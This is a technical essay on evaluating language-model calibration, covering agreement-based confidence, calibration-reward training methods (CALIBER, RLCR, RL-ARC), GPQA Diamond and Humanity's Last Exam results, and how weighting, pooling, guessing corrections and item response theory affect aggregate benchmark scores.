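With ten attempts per question, an agreement rate of 70% has a standard error of 14 points. Reducing that to 4.6 points takes 100 attempts, which gets expensive with long reasoning. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at about 5,280 tokens per question and $50 per million output tokens, or at most 26 cents a question. One pass through the 198 questions costs about $52, and 100 passes cost about $5,200.

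More attempts can't remove the bias in agreement, because a model that makes the same mistake every time agrees with itself completely. In *Binary Agreement*, confidence was measured by agreement among 100 answers, and five Qwen3 models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points on school mathematics but 16.8 points on SciQ. (These figures use a root-mean-square version of ECE, which squares the gaps before averaging them.) Arithmetic slips probably vary from attempt to attempt, while a wrong scientific fact tends to recur.

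*Binary Agreement* presents a method that gets most of this benefit from two answers per question. The tester collects several hundred unmarked questions, has the model answer each one twice, and records only whether the answers match. Suppose 50 of the first answers have token probabilities near 0.9, and the second answer matches in 36 of those cases. The method then replaces 0.9 with 36/50, or 0.72. It does this across the whole range of scores by fitting a step function that never decreases. Whether two answers match is a very noisy measure of agreement on one question, but its expected value is the true agreement rate, so the noise averages out over questions with similar scores. Once the function is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

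The team tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on mathematics and question answering. The table gives averages over 36 model-dataset combinations, with Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Source of confidence | Responses per new question | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 1 | 29.6 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Average probability of all tokens | 1 | 19.7 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
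| Stated in words, in a separate response | 2 | 26.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| *Binary Agreement*, from token probabilities | 1 | 6.9 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| *Binary Agreement*, from a learned score | 1 | 8.3 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 100 | 9.0 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

The lower-compute method matches sampling 100 answers on expected calibration error (ECE), but it is much worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Repeated sampling would therefore still be much more useful to a chemist choosing which answers to check. The lower-compute method doesn't change the model's answers, so accuracy stays the same.

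The correction also weakens when the questions change. When the team prepared it on one question-answering set and applied it to another, ECE was higher than on matching questions, rising from 9.4 to 18.0 points for the version based on token probabilities and from 11.9 to 15.7 for the learned version. Uncorrected token probabilities had an ECE of about 29 points in both cases, so a good part of the improvement remained. The team didn't test GPQA, where models are more likely to repeat a wrong answer consistently. If answers at 72% confidence agree 72% of the time but are right only 60% of the time, a 12-point error remains no matter how many unmarked questions the tester collects.

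### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER*, a training method from Cohere Labs, has a model state its confidence once after reading the question and again after finishing its working. It collects both numbers because the first estimates how often the model would solve the problem over repeated attempts, while the second estimates how likely the answer it has just given is to be right.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a training problem and five succeed. The target for the first number is 5/8, or 62.5%, on all eight attempts. The target for the second is 100% on the five successful attempts and 0% on the other three. In each case the reward falls with the square of the stated number's distance from its target.

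If a model estimates its confidence before reasoning, a user could send questions it seems unlikely to get right elsewhere before it spends thousands of tokens on them, but the estimate can't reflect mistakes in the reasoning. An estimate made after reasoning can, though it may be too high if the model finds its own argument convincing. On three out-of-distribution datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model in *CALIBER* adjusted its confidence in the right direction but only slightly, raising it by an average of 5.0 points during reasoning when the answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 when it was wrong.

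Both numbers need training, and the first was difficult to train. Training compares attempts at the same problem, but those attempts all share one target for the first number. Its reward therefore hardly varied, and the models ended up stating only a handful of different values. The team addressed this by training the first number alone for part of the run, which took 400 of the 500 training steps for the smaller model. Matching each number to its own target seems to matter, since swapping the two targets raised the 30-billion-weight model's ECE on GPQA Diamond from 2.5 points to 14.3.

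### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that earn a reward more likely. In the basic version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, regardless of the confidence the model states.

In 2025 Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty:

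reward = z − (z − c)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. In general the best policy is to state the true chance p, which earns p², so a model gains both from honest numbers and from better answers.

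Lee and Lee extend this with RL-ARC, in which the model also states its confidence r in its reasoning. The reward loses a further 0.4(c − r)² when the answer is right and 0.15r² when it is wrong. The first term discourages high confidence in an answer reached by doubtful reasoning, and the second penalises confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Together they favour slight underconfidence, so a model with a 50% chance of being right does best to state an answer confidence of about 47%.

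The next table compares the effects of each reward on GPQA. Each cell gives accuracy, then the ECE of the confidence stated after reasoning, in points. The first two rows come from *CALIBER*, which used the 198 Diamond questions, and the others from Lee and Lee, who used all 448. For mathematics training, both studies used a selection of about 30,000 problems with numerical answers. HotpotQA's factual questions require combining information from several documents.

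| Model and training questions | Before | Correctness only | RLCR | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere 7B, mathematics | 35.7% / 41.9 | 38.6% / 60.9 | 38.7% / 14.9 | *CALIBER*: 38.2% / 9.3 |
| Cohere 30B, mathematics | 54.0% / 24.8 | 59.9% / 40.0 | 42.8% / 13.0 | *CALIBER*: 58.0% / 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 37% / 52 | 48% / 52 | 40% / 24 | RL-ARC: 38% / 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 37% / 52 | 39% / 61 | 40% / 22 | RL-ARC: 40% / 15 |
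| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 54% / 20 | 53% / 42 | 51% / 12 | RL-ARC: 56% / 5 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 67% / 25 | 56% / 37 | 57% / 9 | RL-ARC: 58% / 9 |

Rewarding only correctness made calibration on GPQA worse in five of the six rows. In the first four, accuracy and ECE add up to between 99.5% and 100%, so the models stated almost complete certainty on nearly every question. In the row where ECE stayed at 52, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 11 points, and its confidence also rose, from at most 89% to about 100%.

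The Cohere 7B model's ECE rose from 20.8 to 21.1 points on held-out mathematics problems from the training source and from 41.9 to 60.9 on GPQA, so a test on mathematics alone would not have shown most of the increase. The trained model was almost always certain on both, but it got 79% of the mathematics problems right and only 39% of GPQA.

The Llama-8B row is harder to interpret. This model had already learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Before further training, it supposedly got 67% of GPQA right, above the expert checkers' 65%, but only 28% of MATH-500, a standard mathematics set. Lee and Lee used another language model to mark the GPQA answers, so the 67% may reflect a marking problem.

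### What the calibration reward costs and what it buys

Every method with a calibration term lowered ECE on GPQA, even though the training data contained no graduate science. The reductions are much larger than chance could produce on 198 or 448 questions, but the exact figures are less certain. For example, an ECE of 2.5 points is smaller than the standard error of the accuracy, which is up to 3.5 points on 198 questions, so a new set of questions would probably give a higher ECE.

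Some of the improvement came with lower accuracy. After RL-ARC training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B got 38% of GPQA right, 10 points less than after training for correctness alone. With 448 questions, that is about three standard errors. The drop is not visible in Lee and Lee's average over six OOD sets, where the two methods score 47.3% and 47.6%. RLCR lowered the Cohere 30B model's accuracy by 17 points on GPQA but by less than one point on mathematics. Other calibration rewards in the same study lowered accuracy far less, and *CALIBER* evaluated one saved version per method, so the 17-point drop could be the result of an unlucky training run. Qwen3-8B did slightly better with RL-ARC than with the basic reward.

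Much of the improvement in ECE also comes from lower confidence overall, not from lower confidence on wrong answers in particular. Lee and Lee tested this by randomly shuffling RL-ARC's stated confidences among the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on the six OOD sets, ECE was 50 points after training for correctness alone, 16 with RL-ARC and 19 with the shuffled confidences, so 31 of the 34 points of improvement remained after shuffling.

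The Brier score leads to a similar conclusion. A model with accuracy *a* that always states *a* has a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). *CALIBER*'s 7B model scored 0.246 on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by stating 38% every time. The 30B model's confidence was more useful, with a score of 0.205 compared with 0.244 for a constant, and an AUROC of 0.73. For Qwen2.5-7B with RL-ARC, AUROC was only 0.53. A chemist could trust that model's average confidence to within about 17 points but couldn't use its confidence in individual answers to pick out the wrong ones.

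### GPQA Diamond at 95%

These small models still have plenty of room to improve on GPQA, but the leading models have little. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on Vals AI's leaderboard with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Frontier models at the end of 2026 will probably score about 95% or more.

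A score of 95.45% is 189 right out of 198, or nine errors. The standard error is 1.5 points, and the Wilson interval runs from 91.6% to 97.6%, which includes the scores of the top 21 models on the leaderboard. Comparing two models question by question separates them only slightly better. If one model was right on ten of the 13 questions where they disagreed, it would lead by 3.5 points, but equally good models would split at least this unevenly about 9% of the time.

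Calibration is even harder to measure. A perfectly calibrated model that is 99% confident on 180 questions and 60% confident on the other 18 would average about two errors in the first group and seven in the second, for the same total of nine. In the second group, the standard error of accuracy is about 12 points, so the test could hardly distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 40% or 80% of the time. In the first group, two errors in 180 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 96% to 99.9%. At 96%, the model would make four times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies.

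ECE doesn't help, because a model that was 100% confident in every answer would have an ECE of only 4.5 points. AUROC would depend on just nine wrong answers, any one of which could shift it by 0.11. One or two faulty answer keys would also make up a noticeable share of the errors. A tester would need 2,200 similar questions to collect 100 errors at this accuracy.

Splitting the score by subject leaves even fewer questions and errors to compare. Vals AI, *CALIBER* and Lee and Lee all give GPQA as a single score in their results tables. Diamond has 93 chemistry questions, 86 in physics and 19 in biology, so a model at 95% in each would make four or five errors in chemistry, about four in physics and one in biology. A second biology error would lower the biology score by about 5 points. The full set is better for comparing subjects, at least for models that still get many questions wrong, because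 it has 183 chemistry, 187 physics and 78 biology questions. At Qwen3-8B's 56%, the standard errors would be just under 4 points in chemistry and physics and 5.6 in biology.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Reasoning models still make enough errors to study on Humanity's Last Exam. Its official calibration error is a root-mean-square error computed from stated confidence, and it is at least as large as the expected calibration error (ECE) on the same bins. If confidence and accuracy differ by 30 points in bins holding half the answers and by 70 points in the rest, the ECE is 50 and the root-mean-square error is 54. Mean confidence therefore can't exceed accuracy plus the official figure, which is the last column below.

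The first five rows are from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The next three are from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used only the questions without images. The last is from a secondary source, the encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
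| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |

Calibration errors have fallen from 80–90 points for the models in the original test to 40–56 points for those of early 2026. For Google's models, rising accuracy could account for the whole improvement. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 41 points and calibration error fell by 38, with no sign that the models became less confident. OpenAI's models, by contrast, seem to have become less confident, as the limit on their mean confidence fell from 92% to 78%.

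The progress hasn't been steady. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an entry with 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34 points, lower than any in the table. Its mean confidence was at most 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy but more than twice the calibration error. A model that scores low on a hard exam therefore isn't necessarily badly calibrated.

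Some of the remaining error comes from faults in the exam. When Zhai and colleagues corrected faulty questions and answer keys, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 46.8% and its calibration error fell from 40 to 32 points. These changes are nearly equal, as expected if the model's confidence stayed the same and more of its answers counted as right. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points. The team used leading models' answers as evidence when looking for faults, which could have biased the new keys towards those models, though experts made the final decisions.

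As accuracy rises, a model's calibration error can also fall without the model becoming less confident. A model that got 75% right and was 100% confident in every answer would have a calibration error of about 25 points, well below Claude Opus 4.6's 40. An error in the twenties would therefore not be evidence that a model this accurate is cautious.

On 17 September 2026, Scale Labs announced on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected copy of the exam in which harder questions from a private reserve replace some easy ones. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which the best score listed by Scale Labs is 60.6% (±3.0 points). The standard error is about 1.5 points, the same as for a 95% score on GPQA Diamond. But the leading model makes about 394 errors on HLE-Diamond, compared with nine for that GPQA Diamond score, so a tester can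 compare its confidence with its accuracy over a much wider range.

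## Combining results from datasets of different difficulty

Researchers who test a model on several question sets often want one number for all of them. That number depends on how much weight each set gets. When the sets differ as much as school science and college physics, changing the weights can also change which method looks best.

### Two averages of the same results

Samplawski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on OpenBookQA and tested it on five datasets. The table gives the results for plain fine-tuning and each dataset's share of two different averages.

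| Test set | Questions | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Share if datasets count equally | Share if questions count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 92.3% | 6.4 | 20% | 31.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 300 | 90.9% | 7.7 | 20% | 19.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 570 | 95.6% | 3.5 | 20% | 36.3% |
| Chemistry | 100 | 53.0% | 23.3 | 20% | 6.4% |
| Physics | 100 | 53.0% | 23.2 | 20% | 6.4% |

Weighting each dataset equally gives 77.0% accuracy and an ECE of 12.8 points. Weighting each question equally gives 88.2% accuracy and an ECE of 7.7 points. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who saw only the second would think the model much better calibrated. No dataset has an accuracy close to 77.0%, since three are above 90% and two are at 53%.

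Question weights also depend on which version of a dataset the team used. The ARC counts here match the public validation questions. The official test sets have 1,172 challenge questions and 2,376 easy ones. If the model had the same scores on those sets, its question-weighted accuracy would rise to 91.9% and its ECE would fall to 5.9 points.

Weighting datasets equally has a different drawback, because small sets then add a lot of noise. The dataset-weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, twice that of the question-weighted accuracy, and about 90% of its variance comes from the 200 chemistry and physics questions.

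An average is easiest to interpret when its weights match the questions the model will get. If half the questions will be college chemistry (53.0% accuracy) and half school science (92.3%), the expected accuracy is about 73%. There is no correct set of weights without a particular use in mind.

### When the weights decide the ranking

The same paper compares methods on six datasets, training a separate model for each. Two of the datasets are versions of Winogrande, and another is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Laplace has a lower ECE than plain fine-tuning on four of the six, but on the two ARC sets its ECE is above 33 points. Here are four ways to combine the six results.

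| Way of combining ECE | Plain fine-tuning | Laplace | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-weighted average | 10.1 | 15.5 | Plain fine-tuning |
| Question-weighted average | 9.3 | 8.1 | Laplace |
| Average rank (1 or 2) | 1.67 | 1.33 | Laplace |
| Worst dataset | 20.1 | 37.9 | Plain fine-tuning |

BoolQ, on which Laplace does well, has 3,270 of the 7,173 questions and so makes up 46% of the question-weighted average. The two Winogrande sets share the same 1,267 test questions and differ only in their training data, so both averages count those questions twice. Researchers should fix the weights before seeing the results, because choosing them afterward could let them make either method win.

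### Pooling can hide calibration errors

A tester can pool all the questions and compute one ECE instead of averaging the datasets' separate ECEs. If the bins are the same throughout, the pooled ECE can't exceed the question-weighted average of the separate ones.

To prove it, let g_dk be the sum of (confidence − result) over the answers from dataset d in bin k, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If dataset d has N_d questions and there are N in total, then

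ECE of dataset d = (1/N_d) × sum over k of |g_dk|

pooled ECE = (1/N) × sum over k of |sum over d of g_dk|

≤ (1/N) × sum over k and d of |g_dk| = sum over d of (N_d/N) × (ECE of dataset d)

The inequality holds because overconfidence in one dataset can cancel underconfidence in another within the same bin. The two sides are equal when no bin has overconfidence in one dataset and underconfidence in another.

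Suppose a model is 80% confident in every answer, and it answers 95% of the questions in one dataset correctly and 65% in another of the same size. If the datasets are pooled, all the answers fall in one bin with 80% accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The ECE on each dataset alone is 15 points, so the average of the two is also 15 points. Anyone working only with the harder dataset would rely on probabilities that are 15 points too high.

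Pooled ECE can exceed the dataset-weighted average. If one dataset has 900 questions and an ECE of 20 points, and another has 100 questions and an ECE of zero, the pooled ECE can be as high as 18 points, while the dataset-weighted average is 10.

Plain fine-tuning leaves models overconfident on almost every dataset, so pooling the results hides little of the miscalibration. Overconfidence on some datasets is more likely to cancel underconfidence on others after a correction, especially one fitted to a mixture of easy and hard questions. By the earlier rough estimate, Qwen3-14B needs a temperature of about 1.5 on OpenBookQA and 2.0 in chemistry. A temperature of 1.75 would leave it about 4 points underconfident on OpenBookQA and 5 points overconfident in chemistry, but the confidence gap over an equal mix of the two would be less than half a point.

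The advantage of pooling is that it reduces chance error. If answers are spread evenly over the bins, a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 12 points on each of the five MMLU subjects in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, but only about 5 points on all 475 questions together. A pooled ECE below the average of the separate ones could reflect cancellation, less chance error or both. The confidence gap for each subject helps to distinguish them, because gaps of opposite sign suggest cancellation.

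### Pooling can inflate discrimination

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pooling datasets can give a model a higher AUROC than it has on any single set. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer on a set where it is 90% accurate, and 60% to every answer on a set where it is 60% accurate. Within each set, all confidences are tied, so AUROC is 0.5.

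Now pool 100 questions from each. There are 90 + 60 = 150 right answers and 10 + 40 = 50 wrong ones, which makes 7,500 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 90 × 40 = 3,600 pairs, and the confidences are tied in 90 × 10 + 60 × 40 = 3,300. So

AUROC = (3,600 + 3,300/2) / 7,500 = 0.70

The whole improvement comes from the difference between the two sets. That difference can help a user who asks both easy and hard questions decide which answers to check first, but it doesn't help a chemist who asks only hard ones.

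Pooling can also lower AUROC. If the same model had 60% confidence on the easy set and 90% on the hard one, the pooled AUROC would be 0.30. Reporting AUROC separately for each subject avoids both problems, though each figure will be imprecise on small sets.

### Correcting for guessing

Averages that mix four-option and ten-option questions have another problem, because guessing earns 25% on one kind and 10% on the other. The usual correction for K options is

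corrected score = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. In the earlier example of a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, both scores (70% with four options and 64% with ten) become 60%.

Correcting for random guessing can make a large difference. Qwen3-0.6B scored 27.2% on the four-option physics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.8% on *SuperGPQA*, which has 9.67 options on average. After correction, the scores are about 3% and 21%, respectively.

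The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options, but real models can often rule out some of them. A model that always rules out two wrong options of four, then guesses between the other two, scores 50%. The formula converts this to 33%, although the model never knew an answer.

If every dataset has four options per question, correcting for guessing can't change the order of the models' averages, because it rescales every score in the same way. If some datasets have four options and others have ten, the correction makes a point on a four-option dataset count 20% more than a point on a ten-option one, which can reverse a close comparison. For example, suppose one model scores 70% with four options and 40% with ten, and another scores 64% and 46.5%. The second has the higher plain average, but the first has the higher corrected average, 46.7%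 compared with 46.3%.

Calibration needs no such correction, because ECE already compares confidence with the accuracy that guessing produces.

### Ceilings and normalised scores

Qwen2.5-7B can gain at most 4.4 points on ARC-Easy and 47 in physics. Its average, which weights each dataset equally, is 23 points below a perfect score, and chemistry and physics account for almost 19 of those points. Differences between strong models' equally weighted averages can therefore come mostly from the hard datasets. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes this as implicitly giving more weight to tasks with more room for improvement, and suggests the geometric mean as one remedy.

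For these scores, the geometric mean would make the imbalance worse. It depends on relative gains, and one point is a bigger relative gain from 53% in chemistry than from 92% on OpenBookQA. An extra point in chemistry therefore raises the geometric mean about 1.7 times as much as an extra point on OpenBookQA, while either would raise the plain average by the same amount.

Another option is to divide each gain by the gain available. In the earlier example, the original model scored 70%, training on OpenBookQA raised this to 72%, and training on the test set's own questions raised it to 85%, so the normalised gain is 2/15, or 13%. This works badly when there is almost nothing to gain. On ARC-Challenge, Samplawski and colleagues measured 91.2% before fine-tuning and 91.8% after. A method that scored 92.4% would have a normalised gain of 200%, and one that scored 90.6% would have −100%. Yet these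 scores are only about seven questions above 91.8% and seven below 91.2%, differences smaller than the sampling error. Datasets with so little room to improve are better left out of a normalised average and reported separately.

### Ranking models instead of averaging scores

Rank aggregation keeps only the order of the models on each test and discards the sizes of the differences between their scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight such procedures, based on voting theory, and criticises the mean for treating tasks of different complexity equally. Rank aggregation can also combine measures with different units, such as accuracy and response time.

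Counting wins can hide large differences in the size of those wins. ScalaBL gets one win on ARC-Challenge, where its ECE for Qwen2.5-7B is 0.3 points lower than Laplace's, and Laplace gets one win in physics, where its ECE is 4.4 points lower than ScalaBL's.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) describe two further problems in *Beyond Arrow*, using results for 23 models on MMLU's 57 subjects. They treated accuracy, response time and answer length as three voters ranking the models. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Each of the three models therefore loses to another by majority vote, so none is the overall winner. The team found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

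Averaging the ranks avoids circular rankings, but it can make the order of two models depend on a third. In high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. The team then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found reversals like this in 44 subjects.

These counts include every subject with at least one problem, and a search over many combinations of models and measures can easily find one. Accuracy also conflicts with speed more than accuracy in chemistry would usually conflict with accuracy in physics. Gordienko and colleagues identify conditions under which majority voting works well. One is that the models can be ordered so that each measure has a single best model, and the other models do worse on that measure the further they are from it in the order.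 This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures.

### Item response models

Item response theory comes from educational testing. Instead of averaging right answers, it estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. In the common two-parameter version,

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is a slope that sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. (Test designers call a the question's discrimination, which has nothing to do with AUROC.) With a slope of 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

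The main advantage appears when models have answered different questions. Suppose model A gets 90% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, while model B gets 85% and 50%. If A answers 100 of each, it averages 75%. If B answers 100 easy questions and 20 hard ones, it averages 79%, although it is worse on both kinds. *GIM* (2026) uses item response scores partly because a score of 0.7 on easy questions doesn't indicate the same ability as 0.7 on hard ones. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that plain averages do badly when many results are missing. Part of its evidence comes from data simulated with the two-parameter formula, which the paper acknowledges favours methods that model difficulty.

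Ability estimates have less of an advantage over accuracy when every model answers every question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) argues that right answers to easy and hard questions affect ability estimates differently, which could delay the point at which a test stops separating strong models. In the two-parameter formula, however, a right answer counts in proportion to its question's slope, whatever the difficulty. If all the slopes are equal and no answers are missing, ability ranks the models exactly as accuracy does. The ability scale stretches the differences between models near 100% accuracy, but also the standard errors of those differences.

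*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that slopes varied roughly tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. By one common criterion, adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one of the eight. The result about guessing may not carry over to science exams, because the safety benchmarks score whether a response is safe, whereas a model that guesses on a four-option question has about a 25% chance of being right.

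Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that there are often few distinct models compared with the number of questions, so the estimates for each question can be imprecise. Asking one model the same question many times doesn't help much, because it doesn't add another model. Models from one family also tend to make similar mistakes, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The method also needs results for every question, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) calls the cost of collecting these a frequent bottleneck. Treating each benchmark as a single question avoids this need, but it removes any information about subjects within a benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes this approach, according to *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026).

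A deeper objection is that a single ability score may not be enough to describe a model. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 openly available models on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, 77.55% of which are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 46 were also in the top 50 on non-STEM subjects, but only 39 were in the top 50 on STEM. Someone using the overall ranking to choose a model for chemistry could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

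Much of that displacement, which is 22% of the top 50, arises because there are fewer STEM questions. Random samples of the same size displaced 14.4%, and random groups of whole subjects displaced 22.4%, so STEM isn't unusual in this respect. Paquin and Jain also estimate a correlation of 0.965 between STEM ability and ability in the other subjects. This gives some support to the suggestion in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) that a single measure of ability may suit language models because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. One number is a fair summary of accuracy for most models, but a minority tuned for reasoning do noticeably better on STEM than expected from that number.

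None of this measures calibration, although Takayama and Shimizu use the probability of the correct option where it is available and combine it with right-or-wrong results from other models. Their method assumes that these probabilities and results have the same expected value. A model that always puts 51% on the correct letter breaks this assumption, because it gets every question right but its average probability is 51%.

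### Calibration within each subject

A stricter requirement is that the model be calibrated in each subject separately. The model with 95% accuracy on one set and 65% on the other would fail on both, even though its pooled ECE is zero.

The requirement is hard to check with small tests. Dividing 475 questions among five subjects and 12 bins leaves about eight in each cell. A more realistic check is whether the confidence gap in each subject is close to zero. Even then, a tester who computes five 95% intervals for a perfectly calibrated model has about a 23% chance of finding at least one that excludes zero. Using 99% intervals reduces this to about 5%.

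Correcting each subject separately requires marked questions from every subject. With only 50 per subject, a temperature fitted to one subject could partly fit noise, so it may be safer to choose a value between that temperature and the overall one. The user also has to know which subject a question belongs to before applying the correction. Even a model that is well calibrated on chemistry as a whole can be overconfident on calculations and underconfident on recall.

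### Reporting the worst subject

In an average across subjects, a good result in biology can offset a bad one in physics. Reporting the result for the worst subject prevents this, but which subject is worst can depend on the measure. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B had its lowest accuracy in mathematics (40.4%) and its highest ECE in biology (28.0 points).

This rule can also change how the methods rank. In Samplawski and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-14B, ScalaBL has a lower average ECE than Laplace over the five MMLU subjects (12.8 points compared with 14.4). But ScalaBL's ECE in its worst subject, physics, is 19.7 points, which is higher than Laplace's 15.9 in its worst subject, biology. Each subject has about 100 questions, so that difference could be due to chance.

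The lowest of several noisy scores is also too low on average. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of five subjects with 100 questions each, its lowest measured score will average about 65%. With 57 such subjects, it will average about 59%. Worst-subject scores are therefore not comparable between tests with different numbers of subjects. The best way to check whether the lowest-scoring subject is really the worst is to test the model on a second set of questions.

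### A results table

A table of separate results avoids most of these problems. The figures below are invented. Accuracy has a 95% Wilson interval, and the confidence gap has an ordinary 95% interval. The last column gives the middle 95% of ECEs from simulations that use the model's actual confidences but assume perfect calibration.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Confidence gap (points) | ECE (points) | ECE range if calibrated |
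|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, 500 questions | Original | 90% (87 to 92) | +2 (−1 to +5) | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| | Fine-tuned | 92% (89 to 94) | +5 (+3 to +7) | 6 | 1 to 3 |
| Biology, 100 questions | Original | 82% (73 to 88) | +4 (−3 to +11) | 10 | 4 to 12 |
| | Fine-tuned | 83% (74 to 89) | +12 (+5 to +19) | 13 | 2 to 9 |
| Chemistry, 100 questions | Original | 66% (56 to 75) | +9 (0 to +18) | 14 | 6 to 16 |
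| | Fine-tuned | 67% (57 to 75) | +22 (+13 to +31) | 23 | 3 to 12 |
| Physics, 100 questions | Original | 61% (51 to 70) | +12 (+3 to +21) | 17 | 6 to 16 |
| | Fine-tuned | 60% (50 to 69) | +28 (+19 to +37) | 29 | 3 to 12 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy in chemistry, but mean confidence rose from 75% to 89%. The original model's ECE of 14 is within the range for a calibrated model, while the fine-tuned model's ECE of 23 is far outside it. In physics, the original model was already somewhat overconfident, so fine-tuning accounts for only 16 of the 28 points.

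The fine-tuned model's dataset-weighted averages are 75.5% accuracy and an ECE of 17.8 points, and its question-weighted averages are 83.8% and 11.9 points. Either pair could go under the table with its weights stated. Publishing a file with each question's subject, correct option and option probabilities would let readers apply their own weights and fit item response models, which require question-level results.
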